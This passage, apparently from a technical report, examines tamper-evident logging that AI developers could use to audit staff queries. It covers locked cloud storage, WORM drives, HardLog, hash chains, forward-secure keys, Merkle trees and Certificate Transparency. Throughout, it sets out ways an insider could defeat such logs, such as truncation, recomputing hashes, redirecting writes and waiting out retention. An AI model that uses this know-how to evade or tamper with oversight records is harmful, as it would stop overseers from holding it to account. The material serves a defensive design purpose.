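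The following month, Sharp joined the team repairing the damage and anonymously demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. In March 2021, after the FBI searched his home, he planted news stories that blamed an outside hacker. The company's shares fell about 20%. He later pleaded guilty, and in May 2023 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*.

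Compliance mode with a retention period of, say, one year would have kept the existing logs, because the one-day policy could not have removed a locked version and Sharp could not have shortened the lock. Governance mode would have been less reliable, since a cloud administrator might well have had permission to bypass it.

Even in compliance mode, Sharp could have cut the bucket's default retention period to one day before he started downloading, because a default applies only to objects that arrive after it is set. The recorder should prevent this by setting an explicit retention date on every object, which overrides the default. AWS also lets a bucket's owner refuse any retention period below a minimum. However, an administrator of the same account could change that rule, so the bucket should be in a separate account that people in Sharp's position can't log in to.

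Investigators caught Sharp anyway, because his home internet connection failed briefly during the theft and exposed his real IP address. Locked logs would have made the case depend less on that accident, and might have exposed him before he joined the repair team. But a lock on AWS logs would not have covered the data he took from GitHub, a separate service that hosts code. He also altered the names of session files to make his coworkers look responsible, and a lock preserves any false name that is already in an entry when it reaches the store.

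### Ways around a locked store

AWS says that the only way to delete an object locked in compliance mode early is to delete the whole account. An engineer would rarely have that power, but an executive could order it. Anyone who looked for the log would notice it was missing, but the entries would be lost unless someone outside the company held a copy.

An administrator can also leave the old entries alone and stop new ones from arriving, either by withdrawing the recorder's permission to write to the bucket or by redirecting its output to a different one. The locked store then holds an intact record up to that day and nothing afterwards. This is another reason for the gateway to withhold answers when it gets no confirmation, though withholding them only helps if the confirmation comes from the locked store.

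Someone who wants to delete a record can also wait until the retention period ends, when the object is as easy to delete as any other. In the opening example, a 90-day lock would have expired about a month before the security team looked. The period needs to be longer than misconduct is likely to stay hidden, which could be years for secret changes to a model's training.

Finally, a lock protects false entries as well as true ones, but the storage service also records when each entry was created, which makes backdating harder. An entry written in July but dated March would carry a July timestamp.

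### WORM drives

Hardware can block changes without a cloud provider. A WORM (write once, read many) drive's built-in electronics reject any command to overwrite or erase data, so even a root user on the attached computer cannot alter what the drive holds. Someone with physical access can still destroy or remove the drive.

The commercial WORM drives that Ahmad and colleagues tested were meant for archives and are slow. One 32 GB USB drive took 1.39 seconds to store 10 MB, a rate of about 7 MB a second, while the assumed log grows by about 23 MB a second. Even if the drive could keep up, it would be full in 23 minutes, and someone would have to replace it by hand because nobody can clear and reuse it. A remote administrator must also read the drive through the computer it is attached to, and has no proof that a compromised computer is returning the drive's real contents.

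### HardLog's separate logging device

Ahmad and colleagues built the audit system HardLog to fix these problems. It sends a machine's log to a small attached computer, which has its own storage and accepts only additions. They assume an attacker breaks in over the network as an ordinary user, then exploits a flaw to gain root. The evidence of the break-in has to leave the machine before the attacker gains root.

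Most audit systems lose this race. They collect entries in memory and send them to safe storage in batches, often tens of seconds apart, because sending each entry separately would slow the machine too much. An attacker can erase entries from memory within a few hundred milliseconds. HardLog divides events into two groups and treats them differently:

1. A program asks the operating system to do something, such as open a file or start another program.
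2. The logger, which runs inside the operating system, writes an entry to a buffer in memory.
3. The logger checks whether the event is critical. Ahmad and colleagues put 11 operations on the critical list, including those that start programs or change permissions, because attackers commonly use them to take control.
4. If the event is critical, the program has to wait. HardLog sends everything in the buffer to the device, and the program continues only after the device confirms receipt.
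5. If the event is not critical, the program continues at once, and HardLog sends the entry shortly afterwards.
6. The device adds the entries to the end of its log. It deletes old ones only on an authenticated command from the system administrator.

For non-critical events, the longest delay before an entry is safe is d = 2t + c, where t is the time needed to send a full buffer and receive confirmation, and c is a small allowance for interrupting other work. The time t is doubled because an entry that arrives just after a transfer has started must wait for that transfer and then for its own. With a 1 MB buffer, t was about 6 milliseconds, so d should be a little over 12. In 1,000 runs in which a test program produced entries as fast as it could, the delay stayed below 15 milliseconds. A 10 MB buffer raised the maximum to 83 milliseconds.

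The HardLog prototype used a $60 circuit board and a $60 drive. Across eight common programs, it slowed the computer by an average of 6.3% compared with no logging, while auditd, the standard Linux audit system, slowed it by 9.5%. The slowdown varied widely between programs. Redis, a database that produced hundreds of thousands of log entries a second, ran 48% slower with HardLog and 64% slower with auditd.

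Fifteen milliseconds may still be too long, because later tests achieved tampering in about 5 milliseconds. A fast attack that used only non-critical events could therefore erase its last traces. HardLog also does not cover anything logged after the attacker has taken over, since a compromised machine can send the device false entries. It does not protect against physical attacks, and it assumes that the administrator, who holds the key that authorises deletion, is trustworthy. An AI developer worried about its own administrators therefore could not rely on HardLog alone unless someone outside the company held the key.

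The division into critical and routine events would suit an AI developer, which could make every query to a guardrail-free model wait for confirmation from such a device and let routine entries follow a few milliseconds later. The prototype's connection carried about 240 MB a second, ten times what the assumed log needs, but that log would fill its 250 GB drive in about three hours. The device would therefore work best as a short-term store for the newest entries until they reach a locked bucket. Nobody maintains the prototype as a product, and Microsoft's *Hardlog* code repository has been read-only since August 2025.

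### The precedent of SEC Rule 17a-4

American financial firms have long had to keep records that they cannot quietly change. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep certain records, many of them for three or six years. Firms that kept these records electronically once had to use a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" format, which meant WORM storage. Cloud providers still sell their locks partly to this market, and AWS notes that a consultancy, Cohasset Associates, has assessed Object Lock for use under the rule.

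In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative to WORM storage, which remains acceptable. A firm may now use a system that allows changes if the system keeps an audit trail of every modification and deletion. The trail must show when each change happened and, where applicable, who made it, and it must allow the firm to re-create the original record.

The audit-trail alternative suits brokers, whose business systems constantly update records and whose regulator can inspect and fine them. It is a weaker model for logs of staff activity at AI developers, because the trail is itself a log, and if the same administrators control it, it too needs protection from them. The amendment also lets a senior executive take over an outside party's duty to give the regulator access to the records if the firm does not. The older arrangement is the better model when the log is meant to hold executives to account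 along with other staff.

### Mistakes and personal data

An employee may paste a password, a colleague's medical details or a customer's file into a query by mistake, and under compliance mode even the company's lawyers cannot have it removed before the lock expires. European data-protection law limits how long companies may keep personal data and gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances. A long lock also gives thieves more time to steal dangerous answers in the logs.

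The recorder can correct a factual error by adding an entry that refers to the faulty one, as accountants do, so that readers see both. Personal data is harder to handle because a correction leaves the original in place. One remedy is to encrypt the text and destroy the key when erasure is justified, although anyone who can destroy keys can also destroy evidence.

Developers have good reason to lock different parts of an entry for different periods. Names, times, model versions and hashes take up little space and reveal less than the text of a query, so a developer could lock them for six years and the text of most queries for one year. The text of queries to models without guardrails could be kept longer, because there are fewer of them and the case for reviewing them is stronger. An unlocked log would make privacy requests easier to grant, but it would also let an administrator delete anything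 in it.

### The price of a year of entries

A developer that logs 2 TB a day and keeps every entry for one year holds about 730 TB after the first year. MindMesh Academy's *Log Lifecycle Management & Search*, a study guide for cloud engineers, lists the AWS prices used below. They are good enough for an estimate, though Amazon's actual charges vary by region and volume.

| Storage | Listed price per GB per month | Yearly cost of holding 730 TB |
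|---|---|---|
| S3 Standard, for immediate reading | $0.023 | $201,000 |
| S3 Glacier, an archive | $0.004 | $35,000 |
| S3 Glacier Deep Archive, for data that people rarely read | $0.00099 | $8,700 |
| CloudWatch Logs, the ordinary log service | $0.03, plus $0.50 per GB on arrival | $628,000 |

Storing 730,000 GB in S3 Standard for 12 months, at $0.023 per GB per month, costs about $201,000. AWS also charges for each upload, so bundling entries into larger objects saves money. The ordinary log service, whose retention period an administrator can change at will, costs three times as much as the most expensive storage that a developer can lock.

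Keeping entries longer does not have to cost more. Six years of entries would take up 4,380 TB. A developer that kept the latest 90 days in S3 Standard and the rest in Deep Archive would pay about $100,000 a year, but reviewers would have to wait hours for older entries. A log that repeated every agent's full input, at 80 TB a day, would raise the cost to about $4 million a year.

For most large developers, storage is a small part of the cost. The $201,000 for a year in S3 Standard is less than the salary of one administrator like Sharp, who earned close to a quarter of a million dollars, according to prosecutors. Staff to run a separate account would probably cost more than the storage. Locking entries for too long would be the expensive mistake, because nobody can undo it. Keeping a year of entries locked in S3 Standard for ten years instead of one would cost about $2 million. AWS lets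 customers set minimum and maximum retention periods, and suggests testing the settings in governance mode first.

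## Hash chains and keys that protect past entries

Locked storage protects entries only until someone with enough power lifts the lock. A hash chain does not stop anyone from editing an entry, but it ties each entry to all the earlier ones, so an edit leaves hashes that no longer match. The rule is

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry(i))

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, h(i) is the hash stored with entry number i, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h(0), usually all zeros.

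### Four entries and one edit

A toy version can be checked by hand. Suppose the log records only how many chips each job used, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Four jobs use 16, 64, 8 and 32 chips. The first hash is 7 × 0 + 16 = 16. The second is 7 × 16 + 64 = 176, which becomes 76. The engineer later changes the second job's entry from 64 chips to 2 but doesn't change the stored hashes.

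| Job | Chips originally recorded | Stored hash | Chips after the edit | Hash the reviewer computes | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | Yes |
| 2 | 64 | 76 | 2 | 14 | No |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 8 | 06 | No |
| 4 | 32 | 12 | 32 | 74 | No |

The first mismatch shows the reviewer where to look. If she continues calculating from the stored 76, entries 3 and 4 give 40 and 12, which match the stored values, so only entry 2 is suspect. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

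The toy function would be useless in practice, because 102 chips would give the same hash as 2. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives a short proof that with SHA-256 the last hash fixes the whole sequence. If two different logs of the same length ended in the same hash, tracing them back from the end would lead to a step where two different inputs to H gave the same output. Nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256.

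A hash chain adds little storage. At 32 bytes per entry, the assumed 200 million entries a day need 6.4 GB of hashes, about 0.3% of the log.

### Cutting off the end and recomputing the rest

A chain on its own has two large gaps. The first is that it doesn't reveal when the newest entries have been deleted. If the engineer deletes jobs 3 and 4 along with their hashes, jobs 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, and consider it realistic because an intruder wants to delete the newest entries, which cover the moments before the break-in.

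The engineer can also complete the tampering shown in the table by replacing the stored hashes 76, 40 and 12 with 14, 06 and 74, so that every hash matches. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can recompute the hashes. At 1 GB a second, rehashing a full day of the assumed log would take 33 minutes.

A reviewer who had noted the last hash, 12, where the person altering the log couldn't reach it would catch both tricks, which is why later designs give hashes to independent parties. Another defence is to add a secret key to the hash calculation. But the machine that writes the log has to use that key, so an intruder who takes over the machine can take the key too.

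### A new key for every entry

The usual tool here is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Checking the tag requires the same key. MACs are much faster than digital signatures, but if the log uses one permanent key, anyone who steals it can re-tag the entire log.

A log has forward security if stealing today's key does not allow yesterday's entries to be forged. Ma and Tsudik credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, who wrote a technical report on the subject in 1997, with first defining the property for audit logs. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined changing keys with a hash chain, and published a journal version in 1999. Their method works as follows:

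1. Before the log begins, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret first key, A(0).
2. For entry i, the logging machine encrypts the text and computes the chain hash h(i) over the encrypted version.
3. It computes the tag z(i) = MAC(A(i), h(i)) and stores it with the entry.
4. It computes the next key, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and overwrites A(i).

Because H works in only one direction, someone who finds A(1001) can compute A(1002) and every later key but cannot compute A(1000). The trusted machine still has A(0), so it can compute all the keys and check any tag. The key that encrypts each entry also comes from A(i) by a one-way step, so a reviewer can receive the key for reading one entry without being able to alter it.

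### An intruder who arrives at entry 1,000

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after it writes entry 1,000 and erases A(1000). He finds the key A(1001) and 1,000 entries, less than half a second of the assumed log.

| What he tries | What happens when the auditor checks every tag |
|---|---|
| Rewrites entry 400 | The tag fails, because a new one needs A(400) |
| Removes entries 400 to 410 | The chain breaks at entry 411 |
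| Deletes entries 401 to 1,000 and writes others in their place | The new tags fail, because they need A(401) and the keys after it |
| Deletes entries 401 to 1,000 and adds nothing | The remaining 400 entries pass |
| Writes false entries from number 1,001 onwards | They pass |
| Deletes the whole log | The auditor has nothing to check, but should notice that the log is gone |

Timing matters too. If he arrives after step 3 but before step 4, he also gets A(1000) and can rewrite entry 1,000.

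Schneier and Kelsey say that the trusted machine will detect deleted entries the next time the two machines communicate. Ma and Tsudik argue that it cannot detect truncation, such as the loss of the last 600 of 1,000 entries, without an expected count. They are right about a log that is still open, because an untampered log with 400 entries looks the same.

They also found a weakness in how an auditor might check the log. The intruder can rewrite entry 600, recompute the chain hashes from there to entry 1,000, and leave the old tags, which no longer match, in place. He then adds entry 1,001 with a valid tag. An auditor who follows the chain and checks only the final tag, as Schneier and Kelsey's procedure for outside reviewers allows, will find nothing wrong. Checking all 1,001 tags exposes the change.

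The method depends on erasing old values such as A(1). If a backup copied the machine's memory while it held A(1), anyone with that backup could get the key for every later entry.

### The developer that kept the first key

Anyone who has A(0) can change entry 400, recompute the chain, and produce a correct tag for every entry from 400 to the present. The trusted machine needs A(0) to check the log, so the machine's owner can always do this. If the developer's security team runs the machine, the method works against intruders and, provided his old rights do not extend to the machine, against the engineer in the opening example, but not against an executive who can give the team orders.

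Moving the trusted machine to an outside auditor does not solve the problem, because the logging machine also holds A(0) at the start, and a dishonest developer can copy the key before the software erases it. Kelsey acknowledged this limit in a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), writing that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

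*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used public-key signatures to separate creating a log from verifying it. A developer could use this to let several outsiders check its log without having to trust them not to alter it, but the developer could still keep copies of its own private keys.

### Closing entries and signed counts

The simplest remedy for truncation is to mark the end of the log. In Schneier and Kelsey's method, the machine closes a log by writing a final entry with the time and then erasing its keys. An intruder who breaks in later can't cut the log after entry 400 and add a false closing entry as entry 401, because the machine has erased the key for that entry.

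A log of staff queries never closes, so the recorder would have to write a closing entry at regular intervals, for example once a minute, stating the time and the number of entries so far. An intruder who deletes the last 600 entries must then either stop the log or add entries that fail the check. In both cases the next valid closing entry never arrives, and an auditor who expects one every minute soon notices the problem. Ma and Tsudik object that writing entries at a fixed rate wastes capacity, because real events come at irregular intervals. That may be true for a small device, but one closing entry a minute adds only 1,440 entries a day to the assumed 200 million.

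Beshane's prototype does something similar for batches of records. For each batch, it signs a statement giving the number of records, the first and last record numbers, and the hash of the previous statement. Preparing and signing a batch of 100,000 records, which the assumed log would produce in about 43 seconds, took 97 milliseconds. But the prototype uses the same signing key for every batch, so an intruder who gets the key can sign a shortened history. Beshane also says that the prototype cannot detect someone replacing the whole log with an older valid copy. Detecting that requires a person or machine elsewhere that has a record of a later count.

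### One running tag for the whole log

Ma and Tsudik's own remedy is to combine the tags of all entries into one and erase the individual tags. In its simplest form, the calculation is

T(i) = T(i−1) ⊕ MAC(K(i), entry(i))

where K(i) is the key for entry i, which the machine erases after use, and ⊕ (exclusive or) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same string twice cancels it out. To remove entry 1,000, an intruder would have to cancel its tag from the total, but he cannot compute that tag without K(1000). He can only keep the running tag as it is, with all 1,000 entries behind it, or destroy it.

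Keeping one running tag also saves space. By Ma and Tsudik's count, Schneier and Kelsey's method adds at least 64 bytes to each entry, or about 12.8 GB a day for the assumed log. Ma and Tsudik had sensors and medical implants in mind, where the extra storage would matter. An AI developer would barely notice it and would choose the running tag for its resistance to truncation.

The drawback is that one damaged entry makes the whole check fail without showing which entry is damaged. If the machine keeps the individual tags to locate it, an intruder can combine the first 400 into a valid tag for a shortened log. Ma and Tsudik mention extended schemes that prevent this.

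They also describe aggregate signatures, which anyone can check with a public key. Hartung (2017), in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, broke two aggregate signature schemes that Ma had published in 2008, along with a third logging scheme by other researchers. All three had security proofs, but Hartung found errors in them. A developer would be safer with well-tested signatures and regular closing entries.

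### Signing keys that never leave a chip

Security chips can generate a private key internally and sign data with it while giving out only the public key, so the developer never has the private key and cannot keep a copy. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) build on this idea for a different kind of record in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, a proposal published by the research organisation RAND.

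Berke and colleagues are concerned with companies that make DNA to order. Such a company cannot easily tell whether a customer's sequence was designed for a safe purpose, because AI design tools keep records in different forms and people can edit those records. They propose a common format for recording how each design came about. Hash chaining links the records, a key bound to hardware signs them, and a public-style append-only log makes later changes visible. They consider all three techniques mature.

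The same parts could protect a log of staff queries:

1. The chip generates its key, and an outside auditor registers the public half.
2. Once a second, the recorder sends the chip the latest chain hash.
3. The chip adds one to an internal counter that cannot go backwards, then signs the hash together with the count.
4. The recorder stores the signature in the log.

One signature a second is enough because each chain hash covers everything before it. If an executive orders a change to an entry from March, staff can recompute the chain, but they need new signatures for every second since then. The chip will sign only with counts higher than any it has already used, so the altered log would show a jump of millions in the count. The auditor can also test for truncation by having the chip sign its current count together with a fresh random number, so an old signature can't be reused.

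The chip signs whatever hash it receives, so it does not protect against entries that were false from the start. The developer might also replace the chip and claim that the old one failed. The auditor would then have to decide whether to accept the new key and would need a record of the old chip's last count to judge what had been lost. Someone with physical access and enough skill might extract a chip's key.

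Berke and colleagues think the main obstacles to their proposal are nontechnical: no body exists to run the shared infrastructure, the requirement would burden some researchers more than others, and few institutions have the staff to review the records and act on them. They recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology. AI developers have fewer parties to coordinate, but someone outside the company must still register the chips and respond when a count is wrong.

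### Nitro and the cost of fast logging

Changing keys protects an entry only if the machine computes the entry's tag before the intruder gains control. HardLog tries to send entries to a separate device before that happens. Software can instead tag each entry immediately, but that can slow the machine badly. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a Linux system built to reduce this slowdown.

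Nitro records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. Its speed comes from designing the recording and the cryptography together:

- Nitro computes tags inside the operating system through eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs there without modifying the system itself.
- It stores entries in a compact form. In one test they averaged 24 bytes, against 850 for the standard Linux audit system, so there is much less data to tag.
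- Each processor core has its own key and running tag, so cores do not wait for one another. The test machine had 36 cores and held about 1.2 KB of secrets in total. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, kept 3.2 MB, which gave attackers more to steal.
- Once Nitro has tagged an entry, it can leave it in memory for longer and move entries to disk in larger groups.

Nitro also occasionally saves an encrypted copy of the running tag. If the final check fails, the auditor can use these copies to find the last point where the log was intact. Encryption stops an intruder from cutting the log at a saved tag and presenting that tag as the current one. In two simulated attacks, each run 20 times, Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unaltered entries.

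Zhao and colleagues report added processor time and lost entries rather than entries per second. QuickLog2, which they considered the best earlier tamper-evident system, increased the processor time of the programs they tested by 15.9% to 895.1%, which at the upper end is almost ten times what the program used alone. They say Nitro improved on earlier systems by 10 to 25 times in stress tests and 2 to 10 times with ordinary programs. The share of entries lost under the heaviest load also varied widely between systems.

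| System | Tamper-evident | Entries lost, lowest and highest of seven stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 30.9% to 98.0% |
| eAudit, a fast ordinary logger | No | 0% to 4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 9.8% to 52.1% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

The third row is the best evidence for designing the parts together, since the same cryptography performed far worse when added to an existing logger. Even Nitro's small losses matter, because if the machine drops an entry after tagging it, the final tag will not match, and the auditor cannot easily tell whether an overloaded machine lost the entry or someone deleted it.

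A variant, Nitro-R, discards repeated entries before tagging them. It removed 88% of redundant entries in the stress tests. It also reduced the added processor time by a further 24% in those tests and 11% with ordinary programs, although the paper's introduction gives an average of 34%. Zhao and colleagues recommend plain Nitro where the integrity of the log matters most. An AI developer should follow that advice, because an agent that sends the same command hundreds of times may be doing something reviewers need to see.

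Nitro would suit the machines that run agents' commands and training jobs, but it has the same limits as the older methods. An intruder with full control can still wipe the disk, and whoever keeps the starting keys can rewrite the log.

### Entries of a fixed size

Staff queries arrive more slowly than system calls, so the cryptography that protects their log entries doesn't need to be as fast. Kao's prototype, written for records of AI use in fields such as clinical trials, created and signed about 35,000 entries a second on one processor core, 15 times the assumed rate. On 16 cores it reached 280,000 entries a second, an eightfold gain that Kao calls nearly linear. The tests used artificial data, and Kao works for a company that has applied for patents on parts of the design.

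The design makes every entry the same size. Each entry has a fixed number of fields, usually 8 to 12 in Kao's experience, and each field is a hash, with the text itself stored elsewhere. One hash might cover the input, another the output, and others the model version, the policy in force and the link to earlier entries. A single signature covers all the fields.

Kao's main reason for making entries the same size is that an entry's length can reveal what it contains, even when the text is encrypted. In a hospital, a large record may mean a scan. At an AI developer, an outsider who saw only the sizes of encrypted entries could tell a two-line refusal from a twenty-page answer, and so might learn which of the engineer's forty queries succeeded. Equal sizes also make storage easier to plan. Twelve 32-byte fields and a 64-byte signature come to 448 bytes per entry, or about 90 GB a day at the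 assumed volume. Kao's own estimate, a few gigabytes per million entries, is several times higher, but Kao gives no breakdown.

Hashing does not hide a field whose contents an outsider can guess, such as an employee's name. Kao warns that poorly chosen field contents could undermine privacy, and the basic construction does not add a random value to prevent such guessing. The construction also uses one unchanging signing key and leaves forward security to future work, so a developer would have to add either keys that change over time or a key held in hardware.

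## Merkle trees and transparency logs

To check one entry against the latest hash of a chain, an auditor has to recompute every link in between. The assumed log grows by 73 billion entries a year. To check an entry from the middle of the year against the year's last hash, the auditor would need data on 36.5 billion later entries, or about 1.2 TB even if each link covered only a 32-byte hash of its entry.

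A Merkle tree reduces the data needed to check that an entry is in the log to about one kilobyte. The log software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains. Like the last hash of a chain, the root commits to every entry below it, but an auditor can get from any entry to the root in a few steps.

### A tree of eight entries

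The toy hash used for the chain also works here. It multiplies the left value by 7, adds the right value and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the log holds eight jobs, the four from before and four new ones, and that they used 16, 64, 8, 32, 4, 24, 40 and 6 chips. To keep the sums short, each entry's own hash is its number of chips.

| Part of the log | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1–2 | 7 × 16 + 64 = 176 | 76 |
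| Entries 3–4 | 7 × 8 + 32 = 88 | 88 |
| Entries 5–6 | 7 × 4 + 24 = 52 | 52 |
| Entries 7–8 | 7 × 40 + 6 = 286 | 86 |
| Entries 1–4 | 7 × 76 + 88 = 620 | 20 |
| Entries 5–8 | 7 × 52 + 86 = 450 | 50 |
| Entries 1–8 (the root) | 7 × 20 + 50 = 190 | 90 |

If the engineer changes job 2 from 64 chips to 2, the hash of entries 1–2 becomes 14, the hash of entries 1–4 becomes 86 and the root becomes 52.

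A real log uses a function such as SHA-256 and puts a different byte in front of each kind of input:

leaf = H(0x00 || entry)

node = H(0x01 || left || right)

Without those bytes, someone could pass off the two joined hashes beneath a node as a log entry. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch holds as many entries as the largest power of two below the total. A six-entry log has entries 1–4 on the left and 5–6 on the right, and its toy root is 7 × 20 + 52 = 192, which becomes 92 when only the last two digits are kept.

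### Inclusion and consistency proofs

An inclusion proof is a short list of hashes showing that an entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the root, 90, and the developer shows her the entry for job 3, with 8 chips. The developer also sends her three hashes: 32 for entry 4, 76 for entries 1–2 and 50 for entries 5–8. She then computes:

1. 7 × 8 + 32 = 88, the hash of entries 3–4.
2. 7 × 76 + 88 = 620, which gives 20, the hash of entries 1–4.
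3. 7 × 20 + 50 = 190, which gives 90, the root.

The result matches the root she holds, so the entry is in the log. If someone had changed the entry to 2 chips, the same steps would have given 46, 78 and 96. In a real log, she would see only hashes of the other entries.

A consistency proof shows that a later log contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose the auditor noted the root 92 when the log had six entries, and the developer now gives her the root 90 for eight. Three hashes are again enough: 52 for entries 5–6, 86 for entries 7–8 and 20 for entries 1–4. She recomputes both roots:

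- **Six entries:** 7 × 20 + 52 = 192, which gives 92.
- **Eight entries:** 7 × 52 + 86 = 450, which gives 50, and then 7 × 20 + 50 = 190, which gives 90.

Both calculations use the hashes 20 and 52, which together cover entries 1–6. If the hash function is secure, both logs must therefore begin with the same six entries in the same order. If the engineer had changed job 2 in the meantime, the developer could not have found three hashes that produce both roots.

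The auditor needs to know the size of each log to join the hashes in the right order. The log server therefore publishes a signed tree head, which contains the log's current size, its root and the time. The signature prevents the developer from later denying that it issued that root.

An inclusion proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more. Doubling the log therefore adds only one hash to each maximum.

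| Period at the assumed volume | Entries | Largest inclusion proof | Largest consistency proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 200 million | 28 hashes, 896 bytes | 29 hashes, 928 bytes |
| One year | 73 billion | 37 hashes, 1,184 bytes | 38 hashes, 1,216 bytes |
| Six years | 438 billion | 39 hashes, 1,248 bytes | 40 hashes, 1,280 bytes |

The tree contains about twice as many hashes as entries, so storing all of it takes about 12.8 GB a day, twice as much as a chain. Beshane's prototype, which builds a tree over each batch of records, took about 4 microseconds to check an inclusion proof for a batch of 100,000 records and 26 microseconds to check the signature.

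Both kinds of proof depend on the tree heads the auditor has kept. If she has none from March, she cannot tell whether someone rewrote March's entries in April. The developer could also show different people different versions of the log, which outsiders can discover only by comparing tree heads.

### A log server that nobody has to trust

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a Merkle tree designed for a log server that may be untrustworthy from the start. Methods with changing keys assume that the machine was trustworthy until an intruder broke in, so they are not enough for an AI developer whose executives might order changes to the log.

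Their design has three parties. Clients send events to the server, the server adds them to the tree and signs a new root after each one, and auditors demand proofs. Clients need to behave correctly only while submitting an event, and at least one auditor must be honest. A client must pass each signed root to an auditor immediately. Otherwise the client could later conspire with the server to remove the event, and nobody else would have a root that covered it.

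Crosby and Wallach insist that a log is tamper-evident only if someone audits it. If the server's operator knows that nobody will check a particular root, they can change anything that only that root protects. Auditors do not need to check every root, but every root must have some chance of being checked. Auditors can divide the work or pick roots at random. A plain hash chain does not allow this because every auditor has to receive every event.

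For their test, they collected four million events from 13 university servers over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to make a log of 80 million. They used SHA-1, which produces 20-byte hashes. An inclusion proof for a randomly chosen event averaged 3,100 bytes. A bare list of 27 hashes would have taken 540 bytes, but their proofs also contained data for searching. With a plain chain, the server would have had to send an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 MB. SHA-1 is no longer secure, so a log built today would use SHA-256.

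One processor core could add 1,750 events a second, and signing took 83% of the time. The paper estimates that signing only one root in every 16 would raise the rate to about 17,000 events a second, seven times the assumed log's average of 2,315. Producing proofs for old entries was a bigger problem. The server produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent events, which were still in memory, but only 32 a second for events from anywhere in the log, because it had to find them on a slow disk.

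Their tree can also prove that a list of search results is complete. Each node stores a summary of the entries below it, and the hashes cover the summaries. In the eight-job log, the summary could be the largest number of chips used by any job below the node. If an auditor asks for every job that used more than 30 chips, the server returns jobs 2, 4 and 7. For entries 5–6, it can send only the hash and summary of the node above them. The summary is 24, which shows that neither job belongs on the list. A developer could mark queries to guardrail-free models in the same way, and an auditor could check that the server had returned every marked query. The check would miss a query if the software that writes the entries had marked it wrongly.

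Crosby and Wallach use the same summaries for "safe deletion", in which the server deletes old events and proves that it kept every event of a protected kind. In one test, the server deleted 98% of the events and 95% of the tree. An AI developer could use this to delete routine queries after a year while showing that it had kept every query to a guardrail-free model.

### Certificate Transparency

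The largest public use of such trees is to protect websites. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to the bank's domain name. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates. If an authority makes a mistake or is hacked, someone else can get a valid certificate for the bank's name and impersonate the bank.

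Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs so that domain owners can find any they did not request. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe the process:

1. The authority sends a new certificate, or a signed draft of one, to a log.
2. The log server returns a signed timestamp, which is the operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed time called the maximum merge delay.
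3. The website presents the timestamp along with the certificate, and the browser can reject a certificate that has none.
4. The log server adds the certificate to its tree and signs a new tree head.
5. Monitors, which are programs run by domain owners or by companies on their behalf, download every new entry, recompute the root and look for suspicious certificates.

Version 2.0 is an experimental specification. The logs that browsers rely on follow version 1 or a newer format derived from it, but they use the same trees and proofs.

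Log operators make four promises that outsiders can check: to add each certificate on time, never to change or remove one, to show everyone the same log, and not to sign tree heads more often than they have declared. The limit on signing protects privacy, because an operator that signed a fresh tree head for every visitor could use it to recognise the visitor later. If an operator breaks a promise, the signatures usually give outsiders proof. Operators do not promise that the certificates are legitimate, and Laurie and colleagues leave domain owners to find bad certificates and get the certificate authority to revoke them.

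The merge delay leaves a gap in which someone can use a certificate before monitors see it. The operator may answer requests with a tree head as old as the merge delay, so Laurie and colleagues put the longest possible gap at twice the delay, or two days at the common setting of 24 hours.

In mid-2021, the checks exposed a one-bit error in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certification authority DigiCert. The bit changed in the stored hash of a single entry, probably because of a hardware fault, and the server signed a root computed from the damaged hash. An outside monitor recomputed the root from the published entries and got a different result. DigiCert could not repair the log because a tree with the correct hash would have contradicted a root it had already signed, so it stopped adding certificates to that log.

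An AI developer would face the same difficulty, because a damaged disk and a deliberate edit can produce the same mismatch. The developer would need a second copy of the hashes to tell them apart, and a procedure for closing a damaged log. Laurie and colleagues describe one for logs that have to shut down. The operator stops accepting entries, publishes a final signed tree head and keeps the old log available while people still need it. The operator can also destroy the signing key, since the log needs no more signatures.

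### Tiles and signed statements

Older certificate logs compute each proof on request from a database. Many newer ones instead publish the tree as fixed files called tiles, each holding up to 256 hashes. Anyone who wants a proof downloads the relevant tiles and builds the proof from them. The format came from the log that protects downloads of software written in the Go programming language. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, announced in 2025 that it would shut down its older logs in favour of tile-based ones.

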